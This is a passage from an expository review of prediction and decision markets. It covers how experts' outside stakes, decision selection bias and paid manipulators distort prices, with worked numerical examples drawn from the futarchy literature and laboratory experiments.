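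She can also concentrate the penalties on lies that could change her decision. A forecaster who reports 10% instead of 15% does no harm, since the mayor uses the park in either case. Boutilier therefore suggests scoring rules that punish errors most heavily near the threshold. For example, the mayor could require the forecaster to bet $200 on rain at even odds whenever his forecast is 50% or more. An honest forecaster would willingly take this bet exactly when he believes that rain is more likely than not. Even if she deducts nothing for the $40 kickback, the range of beliefs at which he would lie shrinks from 30–50% to about 42–50%. To achieve the same by raising the ordinary score, she would have to pay nearly $6,000 for a perfect forecast.

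Offsetting experts' stakes costs more in a market, where each trader normally covers the payment owed to the previous one. Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, and a second relative of the hall's owner, who also gets $40 from the hall, thinks it should be 40%. If she corrects it, she expects to earn $10 but lose the $40, so she keeps quiet unless the mayor makes up the $40. The next relative is in the same position. Boutilier found that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts, even when they all want the same decision. He also saw no easy way to stop traders from misreporting when they expect someone else to change the decision after them.

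### Selling the expert a share of the project

A sponsor who doesn't know an expert's stake exactly can try to outweigh it, for example by giving the expert a share in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert which project to choose and how well it will do, and then always follows the recommendation. They prove that, under certain conditions, any payment that gives the expert no reason to mislead the firm amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

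Suppose a share pays $1 if the chosen project succeeds. The first share costs almost nothing, and each further share costs half a cent more than the one before. An expert who recommends a project with a 70% chance of success buys shares until the price reaches 70 cents. Those 140 shares cost $49 and pay an expected $98, for an expected profit of $49. With a 60% chance, the expert would buy 120 shares for an expected profit of $36. The expert therefore recommends the better project, and the firm can work out the project's chance of success from the number of shares bought. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, which charged an expert for failure, is equivalent to this price list.

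The firm learns the best action and its expected value, but it cannot give the expert a strict incentive to report anything else about the outcome, such as the chance of a very large loss. Rewards for further details would again favour predictable projects over good ones. The firm also gets no forecasts for the projects it turns down, but it never has to take a bad action at random.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the expert cares only about the payment. A private stake in a worse project can outweigh the extra value of the shares the expert would get by recommending the better one. If the expert in the example gets $20 from the 60% project, recommending it is worth $56 in total, compared with $49 for the better project. The expert therefore recommends the worse project and then buys 120 shares, which truthfully reveals its 60% chance of success.

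Shares have the advantage that the firm needs to know only an upper limit on the stake, but it may have to hand over a lot of them. If the firm has a million shares and the factory would lower each share's value from 50 to 49, shareholders would lose a million in total. The builder gains 400,000 from the factory, so she will give the right advice only if she owns more than 40% of the firm. If her profit were larger than the harm to the firm, even owning the whole firm would not be enough.

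*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a reason to give away a large share of the profit even when nobody has a stake in the decision. The firm in their model does not know what its experts could find out or what the research would cost them. Its regret is the gap between its profit and what it could have earned if it had known everything and controlled the experts. The contract with the smallest worst-case regret pays each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a single expert gets half. If information is worth $100,000 and costs the expert nothing to obtain, the firm gives away $50,000 unnecessarily. If it costs $51,000, half the profit does not cover the work, and the firm misses a net gain of $49,000. No contract guarantees a regret below half of what the best information is worth.

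An expert who gets half the profit will also not be swayed by a stake smaller than half the harm from the wrong decision. This protection weakens as the firm adds experts. Nine experts get a tenth each, so a stake of over a tenth of the harm is enough to sway one of them. Experts must also accept a loss when the project loses money, which many cannot afford.

Traders in a market can usually profit from a project's failure by selling its shares short. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a sponsor who always follows the experts' advice should not allow short selling, at least when any expert might hold information that changes the decision. Short sellers would have a reason to get a bad project chosen. But without short selling, the market cannot pay people in proportion to how much they improve the forecast, which is a major reason to use a market.

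### When traders know about each other's stakes

Most markets don't deduct stakes or hand out large shareholdings. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study an ordinary prediction market in which one trader also gains from a high price. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and uses the final price to decide how much vaccine to buy. Alice, who works for a vaccine maker, trades first, and Bob, who has no stake, trades last. Each has one piece of private information, which points to either a high or a low chance of widespread flu. Everyone knows the size of Alice's stake.

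With one set of their numbers, Alice's information alone implies a 64% chance if her information is high and 54% if it is low. Bob's information matters much more. Depending on what he knows, his trade will move the price to 100% or 10% if he thinks Alice's information is high, and to 90% or 0% if he thinks it is low. Convincing him that it is high therefore raises the final price by ten percentage points in either case. Suppose the vaccine maker earns $10 for each percentage point, and the market's payments are scaled to match. If Alice has low information but trades as if it were high, she loses an expected $21 in the market and gains $100 outside it. Bob therefore cannot safely infer from a price of 64% that her information is high.

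The market can still end up with the right price. If Alice has low information, raising the price to about 75% would cost her $100, as much as she could gain by fooling Bob. If she has high information, the same move costs her only $28, because 75% is closer to what she believes. So an Alice with high information trades up to 75%, Bob infers that her information is high, and he moves the price to the right level given what they both know. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers show their ability by taking degrees that less able workers would find too much trouble.

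Prices can reveal everything in this way if and only if Alice is willing to push the price at least as high with high information as with low information. This is always true if her information is independent of Bob's. It can fail if low information also implies that Bob is likely to react strongly to her trade, since she then has more to gain from deceiving him. Even when the condition holds, there can be other equilibria in which prices reveal less. In some, Alice makes the same trade whatever she knows, so Bob learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibria. One is that Alice and Bob are jointly better off in them if the outside payoff rises ever faster with the price.

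It matters that Bob trades last. If Alice traded last and believed the probability was 54%, she would raise the price until another percentage point cost her more than the $10 it brings in. With these numbers she would stop at about 73%, and nobody would trade after her to correct the price.

Bob also has to know about Alice's stake. Suppose he knows only that there is some chance she works for a vaccine maker. An Alice with no stake and high information simply trades to 64%. An Alice with a stake and low information can make the same trade for $21, and will do so if Bob would believe her. Chen and colleagues prove that once the stake is large enough to make this worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals all the information, however small the chance that Alice has a stake. The theorem does not measure how much information is lost. If one Alice in a hundred has a stake, Bob can still mostly trust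 a price of 64%, but in an anonymous market he may have no idea how many traders have one.

### A bad contractor in a market that rarely settles

Flu bets always settle, so lying always costs Alice money. Some decision markets are designed to settle bets only rarely. Officials see the prices and usually make the choice themselves, in which case the exchange cancels every bet. In, say, 1% of cases, a lottery replaces their choice and the bets count. This is meant to get traders to estimate what each option would cause, rather than the circumstances in which officials would choose it.

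Critics of futarchy argued in 2025–26 that such a market would let rich companies buy decisions. They imagine two firms competing for a government contract. Honest Little Guy would do the better job, but Pork, Inc. has more money. If the lottery intervenes, a coin toss decides between them. Otherwise officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. Let B be what the contract is worth to Pork, and let L be what Pork loses on its bets if they settle. Pork gets the contract from officials with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2%, and its bets on itself settle with probability 0.5%. Manipulation therefore pays as long as

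0.005 × L < 0.792 × B, which means L < 158 × B.

For a contract worth $1 million, Pork could risk about $158 million. This slightly overstates the danger, because officials who follow prices 80% of the time would pick Pork the other 20% of the time even if its price were lower. Manipulation therefore raises Pork's chance of being chosen by 60 percentage points, not 80. That lowers the limit to about $119 million, which is still more than 100 times the contract's value.

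Other traders have little reason to correct the price, since they also profit only in the rare cases when bets settle. Meanwhile, their money is tied up when it could be earning interest elsewhere.

Each bet settles only 0.5% of the time, so dividing payments by the probability that they settle, which solved the problem for traders without stakes, would multiply every gain and loss by 200. Suppose Pork's true chance of finishing on time is 70% and its rival's is 80%. The cheapest lie that puts Pork ahead is to move both forecasts to about 75%, with Pork's slightly higher. On the $1,000 quadratic scale, this lie would have an expected cost of $5 if both bets always settled, but at a 0.5% chance of settling it costs two and a half cents. Multiplying payments by 200 brings the expected cost back to $5. Pork can still afford to lose $119 million in the rare cases when bets settle, but that sum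 now moves prices only as far as $594,000 would in an ordinary market.

So division restores the expected cost of lying but doesn't change the stake. Five dollars will not deter a company from lying to win a $1 million contract. To deter it through the scoring rule alone, the sponsor would need to offer about $119 million for a perfect score, before multiplying by 200. Otherwise the sponsor has to rely on other traders to correct the price, so that Pork has to pay again each time it pushes the price back.

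Those traders need collateral, which is money set aside to cover possible losses. Without it, Pork or anyone else could make huge bets and go bankrupt in the rare case where they had to pay. The table shows the position of an honest trader who moves both forecasts from 75% back to their correct values. It assumes the money is tied up for a month and could otherwise earn 4% a year.

| How bets settle | Expected profit | Money needed | Interest lost |
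|---|---|---|---|
| Both always settle | $5.00 | $105 | $0.35 |
| Each settles 0.5% of the time | $0.025 | $77.50 | $0.26 |
| Each settles 0.5% of the time, payments × 200 | $5.00 | $15,500 | $52 |
| The same, with lottery collateral | $5.00 | $105 | $0.35 |

Multiplying the payments also multiplies the collateral, so the return on each dollar set aside stays just as low. The trader would give up $52 in interest for an expected profit of $5. Pork also has to set aside money, but it stands to win a contract.

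The last row shows lottery collateral, a reply to the critics. A trader needs the $15,500 only if the lottery selects the relevant bet, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. Someone could sell claims that pay $1 in that event and nothing otherwise, at a fair price of half a cent each. The trader buys enough claims to cover the possible losses on both bets, for $105, and gives them to the exchange as collateral. Unlike betting on credit, where traders are billed if the lottery selects their bet, this ensures that the money to pay for losses exists. Wang and Pfeiffer's insurers would serve much the same purpose.

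Somebody must still have the $15,500 available, but a seller who covers many decisions needs much less than the sum of all the claims. If a city awards 100 contracts and its lottery always picks exactly one of them, a seller with equal claims outstanding on all 100 can cover the payout with what traders paid for the claims. The seller needs reserves if traders want far more collateral for one contract than for the rest, which is likely if somebody is trying to manipulate that contract.

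The trader also takes on a different kind of risk, because in 99 cases out of 100 the claims expire and the trader loses the $105, and the profit comes from rare large payments. That suits a fund that makes thousands of such bets better than a local engineer who knows that Pork's bridges collapse. Pork can buy the same claims at the same price, so lottery collateral removes its advantage in tying up money, but Pork still has the same motive. The city could deduct the value of the contract from Pork's winnings, as Boutilier's rule requires, but only if it knew which traders were working for Pork.

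## Why a price conditional on a policy need not show the policy's effect

The lottery in the Pork, Inc. market is meant to solve a problem that exists even when every trader is honest and nobody cares which option wins. A conditional price estimates what will happen if an action is taken, but a decision maker wants to know what will happen because of it. The two differ when the decision reveals something that traders did not know when they traded. Hanson calls this difference decision selection bias.

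### A chief executive whom the board knows better

Suppose traders believe that a company's shares will be worth 50 if the board dismisses the chief executive. If the executive stays, they think the shares are equally likely to be worth 70 or 28, depending on whether a secret project works. The average is 49, so the board should dismiss the executive if it knows only what the traders know. But the board has seen the project's results and will keep the executive only if the project works. Traders who know this will pay up to 70 for a share in the "keep" market, because trades there stand only if the executive stays. The "keep" price can then be 20 above the "dismiss" price, even though the traders' own information implies that dismissal is better by 1 on average.

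Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates this with a graph on which each point gives the share's value with and without the executive. The board knows the true point, but traders know only that it lies somewhere in an oval. At the oval's centre, the share is worth more without the executive. But each market price averages only the points at which the board would take the action that price is conditional on, and this makes the price for keeping the executive higher than the price for dismissal. Hanson chose the oval to produce this reversal and found that most other shapes do not.

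A board this well informed does not need the prices, but they would mislead others, such as shareholders who vote on the executive's future without having seen the project.

### The bronze bull

In January 2026, critics of futarchy gave a political example. They imagined a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull for Times Square, ten times as tall as the one near Wall Street. The statue would slightly lower national welfare, but traders may believe that a country approves such a statue only when its economy is strong.

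Suppose the welfare measure will be 100 in a strong economy and 90 in a weak one, with even odds, and the statue lowers it by 1 point. The government approves the statue 70% of the time when the economy is going to be strong and 30% of the time when it is going to be weak. Given approval, the chance of a strong economy is 70%, so expected welfare is 97 − 1 = 96. Given rejection, it is 93. The statue passes by 3 points even though it lowers welfare by 1. It would pass whenever the chance of approval is above 55% in a strong economy and below 45% in a weak one.

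The reverse can happen to a bailout. Suppose a rescue package would add 1 point whatever the state of the economy, but governments approve such packages with probability 70% in bad times and 30% in good times. Expected welfare is then 94 given approval and 97 given rejection, so the government rejects a useful policy because approval is a sign of bad times.

The bias is worst when traders know least about the economy. If they were already 95% sure that it was strong, the good news implied by the bull's approval would add only 0.87 points, and the bull would not be approved.

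### Ten years of argument

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), Anders_H, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, imagined a presidential election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. A market takes bets on whether North Korea will attack an American city with nuclear weapons. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the winner doesn't affect the chance of an attack in any of them. Kim Jong-un keeps power in four states and attacks in two of those. Clinton wins in three states, one of which ends in an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which does. Traders, none of whom has inside information, therefore price the risk at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters who follow the prices elect Bush to reduce the risk of an attack, although that risk is 2/7 whichever candidate they elect.

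One remedy is to run separate markets for the cases where Kim survives and where he falls, then weight the results by the probability of each case. This gives 2/7 for both candidates (½ × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7). But each additional common cause multiplies the number of markets, and the exchange would have to cancel most of the bets. Anders_H preferred to commit the country in advance to choosing its president by the prices alone.

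In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Hanson had already linked to decision markets in the 2002 slides. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Your choice cannot change what is in the boxes. But people who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, so traders betting on your winnings would price that choice near $1 million and taking both boxes near $1,000. If you followed these prices, you would take only the closed box.

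*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that an agent that repeats what has gone well ends up following evidential decision theory. Some philosophers think taking one box is the right answer to Newcomb's problem, but fewer would defend turning down the bailout.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), argued that binding the decision to the prices doesn't remove the bias. Suppose you think a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to you. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin and refund your money unless heads is more likely than tails. The ticket is now worth 60 cents, because it counts only if the chance of heads is 60%. Other traders can play the same role as the scan. If you expect them to bid the price up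 only when they have learned that the chance is 60%, you should offer more than 40 cents.

Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels bets on the other. Bolton Bailey ran this game on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, and revealed which kind of coin B was a day before the close. Before that, coin B's price rose to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. A price of 90% makes sense if traders thought there was about a 14% chance that the wrong coin would have the higher price even after the announcement. But everyone knew what coin B was by the close, so the early bias could not cause a bad choice.

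Dynomight then described a game in which it could. Each day has a 1-in-30 chance of ending the market and an equal chance of revealing whether coin B always lands heads. In 200 such games, the market would end first in 100, and a ticket on coin B would win 59 of those. In the other 100, the reveal would come first, and the ticket would count only in the 59 where coin B always lands heads, all of which it would win. It therefore wins 118 of the 159 games in which it counts, which makes it worth 74 cents. A ticket on coin A is worth only 60 cents, so when the market ends first, the organiser flips coin B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but by the same arithmetic the organiser would flip coin B even if its chance of heads were 43%.

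Dynomight also offered a theorem that no payment formula that refunds bets when the price ends below some cutoff can make traders always bid their overall estimate of the chance of heads. For example, two traders might agree that the price has a 50% chance of ending above the cutoff, and that the coin would then have a 60% chance of heads. If the price ends below it, one thinks the chance of heads is 50% and the other 20%. Their overall estimates are therefore 55% and 40%, but they disagree only about cases in which their bets are refunded. Any such formula gives them the same expected return, so they will bid the same. Othman and Sandholm's theorem also relies on the fact that nobody tests a forecast for an action not taken.

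The reader Baram Sosis found that the first version of the proof assumed too little agreement between the traders, and Dynomight corrected it. Another reader objected that a second market covers the cases the first one ignores, and that a decision maker needs only the right ranking, even if the prices are wrong. The theorem doesn't settle this objection, but the game with the random ending shows that the ranking can be wrong too.

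So8res, also commenting on the essay, argued that the bias should stop short of changing the decision. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of heads, but you accidentally bid it up to 51 cents five minutes before the close. You set that price yourself, so it isn't evidence that somebody has discovered the coin is good, and you should sell. Whoever pushes an option into first place should therefore ask what it is really worth. This reasoning protects against a bad enough coin. In the random-ending game, if coin B had a 40% chance of heads, a winning bid for it would buy a ticket worth only 57 cents, so its price would stay just below 60 cents. The reasoning doesn't protect against the 59% coin, because the buyer who puts that coin in front still gets a ticket worth 74 cents.

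Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that both coin games produce badly biased prices. He argued that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. Organisations can avoid this by letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision, and using prices from just before it. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can run a market at each possible moment with "wait" as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the sponsor could pay more for information shortly before the prices count, to encourage traders to reveal anything they are holding back.

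In an earlier exchange, Dynomight pressed Hanson to say whether prices converge to causal effects. Hanson did not say which kind of estimate decisions require, only that the bets and the decision should use the same kind.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, partly agreed with Hanson. It compared the coin game to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that takes deliberate effort to exploit. It also reported that Manifold's traders had beaten a user called Tumbles 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors by playing whichever move had the highest price, though a player choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

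### What keeps the bull standing

Hanson's remedies address information that affects the decision but is not yet in the prices. The critics replied in January 2026 that traders can create the bias themselves. If they all believe that the bull is approved only in good times, a trader with good news about the economy will buy approval shares, since those are likely to count. This raises the approval price and helps make the belief true. The shared belief also lets traders put all their money in one market instead of dividing it between two.

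The argument is weaker for bad news. A trader who expects a weak economy would want to sell rejection shares, but selling them lowers the rejection price and makes the bill more likely to pass.

For the bull to keep passing, traders must be unsure about the economy and think that others know things they don't. They must also agree on what approval means. If half of them saw a giant bull as a sign of desperation, its approval would convey little good news. The critics' model assumes approval rates such as the 70% and 30% rather than deriving them from what traders do.

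The result also depends on no trader being able to tip the decision alone. In the example, approval shares trade at 96 and rejection shares at 93. A rich trader with no news about the economy could sell approval shares down to 94.5 and buy rejection shares until they trade just above that. The government would then reject the bull because of these trades rather than bad news, so the rejection shares would be worth 95, more than the trader paid for any of them. So8res's argument against the bull therefore works unless traders are too small to do this or fear that other people's trades reflect bad news.

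Evidence from real organisations is thin. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on how well possible car features would do in market research. Bets counted only if Ford tested the feature. Features with low or middling prices did worse in the research than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test an odd feature only if managers knew something in its favour, but ordinary optimism would produce the same pattern.

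### Timing a proposal to catch good news

A proposer with a stake can create the harmful sequence on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on a forum for Ethereum researchers, imagines an organisation whose tokens trade much like shares. A proposal passes if the token's price given passage is at least 2% higher than its price given failure. Someone asks for $600,000 for a growth campaign before knowing whether a major exchange will join the promotion. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if the exchange joins, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 if it does not. On average the organisation loses:

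0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000 = −$280,000.

If $300,000 of value moves the token's price by 1%, approving the campaign unconditionally would lower that price from 1.00 to about 0.991. But suppose traders expect to hear from the exchange before the market closes, and expect the campaign to pass only if the news is good. Tokens that count only if the campaign passes are then worth 1.02, and traders will pay that from the first day.

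This does no harm as long as the campaign passes only with the news. It then passes one time in five and brings in $600,000 more than it costs each time, so the organisation gains $120,000 per proposal on average. The essay concedes that its price of 1.02 is too high if the campaign can also pass without the news, because traders will pay less when bad campaigns might pass. With these exact numbers, even a slight chance of a bad campaign passing would take the price below the 2% hurdle.

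Without the hurdle, campaigns can pass even when they are expected to lose money. Suppose the market closes at an unpredictable time, as in Dynomight's second game, and the news has an 80% chance of arriving before the close. Out of 100 such campaigns, 16 pass after good news and gain $600,000 each. Another 20 reach the close without news and lose an average of $280,000 each if they pass. The average gain across these 36 campaigns is about $111,000, so the price given passage stays about 0.4% above the price given failure, and the 20 campaigns without news do pass. A proposer who waited for the news would succeed 20 times in 100. Proposing early raises that to 36, but lowers the organisation's average gain per proposal from $120,000 to $40,000.

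A fixed closing time would stop this if only the final price counted, because the price would fall as the close approached without news. But averaging prices over a longer period, which Buterin recommended as a defence against sudden manipulation, weakens this protection because high prices from before the announcement still count when the exchange declines on the last day. Traders who foresee this will pay less early on, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

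A proposer who earns money from the campaign loses only the cost of submission if the proposal fails. The proposer can submit it while the main uncertainty is unresolved and schedule the announcement for the trading period. Someone with a good proposal can also gain by leaving a valuable detail unsettled until trading has begun. The proposer doesn't have to lie or trade to do this, so monitoring for suspicious trades will not catch it. Informed traders may even help by buying approval tokens cheaply and placing an order to sell them just below the passing price, so that they have sold before the proposal passes.

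The organisation could require proposers to settle every important detail first, but then someone has to judge which proposals comply, and that person can block good ones or favour friends.

Selection bias sometimes protects an organisation. A commenter on the essay described a request to be hired, at above-market pay, by the cooperative behind Kleros, an online arbitration service. Such a hire might cost the organisation 1–2% of its value, but the commenter would sell its tokens at a 5–10% discount conditional on approval, partly because approval would show that Kleros gives in to such requests.

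### Randomising the decision or the settlement

A lottery can break the link between the decision and the news. In one design, a coin flip sometimes makes the decision, and bets on the chosen action count whether the coin or the market chose it. With ordinary payments, this achieves little. If the coin decides 5% of cases, the government approves the bull 69% of the time in good times and 31% in bad, and the markets still favour it by 2.8 points. The coin would have to decide more than three-quarters of cases before the markets stopped favouring the bull.

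The critics concluded that randomising decisions does not work, but it does work if each payment is divided by the action's chance of being taken, as Chen and colleagues do. A bull that the government builds only because of the coin then counts 39 times as much as one that the markets had approved, and the prices show the effects of both approval and rejection.

*Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this method for choosing which AI studies to replicate, and suggests that the simplest version would give each study a 5% chance of being chosen. Random choice is easier to justify here than with bulls, because a randomly chosen replication is still useful and a randomly chosen bull costs half a billion dollars.

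The other design randomises settlement, as in the Pork, Inc. market, where bets count only if a lottery replaces the officials' choice. In Hanson's version, someone rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to choose the policy. The exchange cancels every bet when officials choose, so traders gain nothing by predicting those choices. This answers the critics' objection that traders would still allow for officials' habit of following prices. Their better objection is that distorting the bets costs little when they rarely count.

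Hanson also suggests a lottery that randomly rejects only 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a policy. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the bull example suggests they would. The table assumes the markets keep favouring the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% of the time in bad times.

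| Design | Price given approval | Price given rejection | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 96 | 93 | +3 |
| Coin decides 5%, ordinary payments | 95.9 | 93.1 | +2.8 |
| Coin decides 5%, payments divided by probability | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| Bets count only when the coin decides | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| Random rejection of 5%, all rejections count | 96 | 93.2 | +2.8 |
| Random rejection of 5%, only random rejections count | 96 | 97 | −1 |

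In the last row, both prices describe cases that the markets favoured, so the state of the economy is the same in both and the difference between the prices is the statue's real effect. Random rejection never forces a government to build something it doesn't want. But people may disagree about what counts as a change, since rejecting a stimulus in a slump can be as drastic as passing one.

Random approval also gives proposers with a stake a new reason to submit bad ideas. If a coin flip decides 5% of cases, an otherwise hopeless request for $1 million has a 2.5% chance of passing, so submitting it is worth an expected $25,000 to whoever would get the money.

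## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

The effect of trying to push a price depends on how other traders respond, which is hard to study in real markets because manipulators hide. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the correct price, chooses who gains from a wrong one, and can run the same market with and without those people. Experiments since 2006 have found effects ranging from no harm to a complete loss of the information in prices. The more hopeful results came with a theory that manipulators can make prices more accurate.

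### How a manipulator could improve a price

In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) built a full model from Hanson's 2002 sketch, in which traders discount manipulation they expect. They started from the economist Albert Kyle's model of a market where some traders have inside information, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total of their orders. They added a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target and whose displeasure grows with the square of the distance from it. The other traders are unsure what the target is. In this model, the average target has no effect on prices, and more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate.

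A version with a single round of trading shows why. Suppose shares in the factory firm are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation σ of 4. Orders from people without information have a standard deviation s of 1,000 shares. Professional traders fill all orders at a price that lets them break even on average:

p = 50 + λ × (total orders − expected orders), where λ = σ/(2s).

An unexpected order for 1,000 shares therefore raises the price by 2. If everyone expects the builder to buy 5,000 shares, her purchase doesn't move the price. But if she stayed out to save money, the others would take the missing orders for bad news and the price would fall by 10.

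The unpredictable part of her order acts like extra random trading. In Kyle's model, one trader who knows the true value expects to earn σs/2, and that trader's orders remove half the variance in the share's value, whatever s is. Suppose researching the true value costs 5,000. When s is 1,000, the research would earn only 2,000, so nobody does it, and the price stays at 50 with a typical error of 4. If uncertainty about the builder raises s to 3,000, the research would earn 6,000, so somebody does it, and the typical error falls to about 2.8.

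This claim is about averages. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to a worry that coal and oil companies would distort markets on climate change. He conceded that a manipulator who buys more than others expect does raise the price on that occasion. In the example, buying 3,000 more shares than expected still adds 2 to the price. But he argued that the mere possibility of such trades attracts people who expect to win money from manipulators. A reader asked how an insider with real information could move the price if a manipulator could not, since neither can prove which they are. In the simple model both can move it, and an insider on average moves it halfway to the true value.

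The theory assumes that other traders have enough money to trade against manipulators. A researcher who finds that the shares are worth 58 would spend about 108,000 on 2,000 shares when s is 1,000, and about 324,000 on 6,000 shares when s is 3,000. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an earlier draft of the paper by Hanson and Oprea, also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. Hanson can treat manipulators as random traders only because he assumes their aims are unrelated to the true value. That assumption would not hold for a terrorist who bets against the target of his own planned attack.

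### A push in a known direction

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran an early test in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes its design, which came from a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder. An asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the second amount it would not pay, so together they knew what it would pay. Hanson and colleagues then gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders could work out that these manipulators would try to raise the price. They allowed for this, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate.

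A 2007 follow-up by Oprea and colleagues added observers, who could not trade but earned a fixed sum for guessing whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators were all given the same target, chosen without regard to the asset's true value, and earned a bonus for each observer who guessed it. They tried to move prices, but the observers guessed no worse than before.

In both experiments the manipulators bore their own trading losses but shared the benefits of manipulation, so each had a reason to leave the manipulating to the others. There is also some doubt about how well such markets combine traders' information. Hanson and colleagues confirmed Plott and Sunder's main results in 2006, but *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a larger replication attempt that largely failed. If prices barely combine traders' information even without manipulators,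 then finding that manipulators do not make prices worse is little evidence that the markets resist manipulation.

These experiments also did not test the claim that manipulators improve prices. Manipulators are supposed to do this by prompting others to do research or bring in more money. Nobody could respond in either way, because the experimenters gave traders their information free and fixed how many could take part.

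### A manipulator who knows the answer

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to make manipulation easier. In each of 20 three-minute rounds, eight people traded shares worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right two times in three. Each extra hint on one side doubles the odds, so if six hints favor 100 and two favor 0, the odds of 100 are 16 to 1 and the price should be about 94. Observers watched the trading and divided 100 units between the two possible values, under a scoring rule that rewarded them for following their true beliefs.

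One of the three sessions had ordinary traders, one gave the same number of traders more cash, and one added manipulators. Four people took turns as manipulator, with at most one active in a round. The active manipulator knew the true value and held 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, while each trader held 300. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the observers invested in the wrong value, not on trading profits or losses. The manipulator earned $12.50 a round if the observers put everything on the wrong value and $6.25 if they put half on it. The others knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds or which way the manipulator would push the price.

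The correlation between average prices and the price implied by all the hints together was 0.69 in the ordinary session, 0.59 with more cash, and 0.02 with manipulators. Observers with earlier experience as traders or observers did no better than chance. New observers did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to seek them. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money when a manipulator was active. Hanson and Oprea's theory requires the reverse, because it relies on informed traders entering a market to win money from manipulators. Here the manipulator was the best-informed person in the market.

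The evidence is weak because each condition had only one session. The same eight people produced all 20 prices in the manipulated session. In the four rounds of that session without an active manipulator, average prices were 56, 56, 61 and 63, while the traders' hints implied one price near 6 and three of 80 or more. Either the fear of manipulation was enough to make prices inaccurate, or this group would have traded poorly anyway.

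Deck and colleagues found that manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the standing offers to buy or sell. The balance between buy and sell offers still differed according to the true value, and the observers who earned the most followed it. But with a manipulator present, sell offers outnumbered buy offers on average whether the shares were worth 0 or 100, so an observer had to know what was normal for that market to learn anything from the balance. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, also found that forecasters do better when they see every offer and trade than when they see only a summary of prices. However, a manipulator who knew that observers were watching the offers could make more of them.

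### False bets that cost nothing

In those markets every bet settled. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested markets that cancel the bets on whichever action is not taken. Cancelling bets gives even a trader without a stake in the action a reason to lie. The traders in the experiment earned money only from trading. Two urns each held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and the traders knew how many. A computer used the market prices to choose an urn, with the goal of drawing a black ball.

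In their first experiment, 398 people recruited online each traded alone against an automated market maker for eight rounds. For some, the computer always chose the urn with the higher price. For others, depending on the group, it chose at random with better odds for that urn, chose by a coin flip, or drew from both urns. The starting prices made lying profitable in about half the cases, and in these it paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

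People lied, but not much. When lying was profitable, the errors in the two prices totaled about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns, and about 6 points more if it followed the prices, whether strictly or with some randomness. Across all cases, the worse urn ended with the higher price 22% of the time when the computer strictly followed the prices, 17% when it drew from both urns, and 19% when it flipped a coin.

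The randomised rule did not make people more honest, and its random choices raised the share of wrong draws to 40%. Teschner and colleagues concluded that a decision maker should simply follow the prices. However, they do not mention dividing payments by the probability of each choice, which gives traders the incentive to be honest in Chen and colleagues' scheme. Their rule was also far more random than that scheme requires. But people lied so little in the experiment that even a lottery that overruled the prices only 5% of the time and removed all manipulation would, by the experiment's figures, leave about 21% or 22% of draws wrong, hardly better than the 22% under the strict rule.

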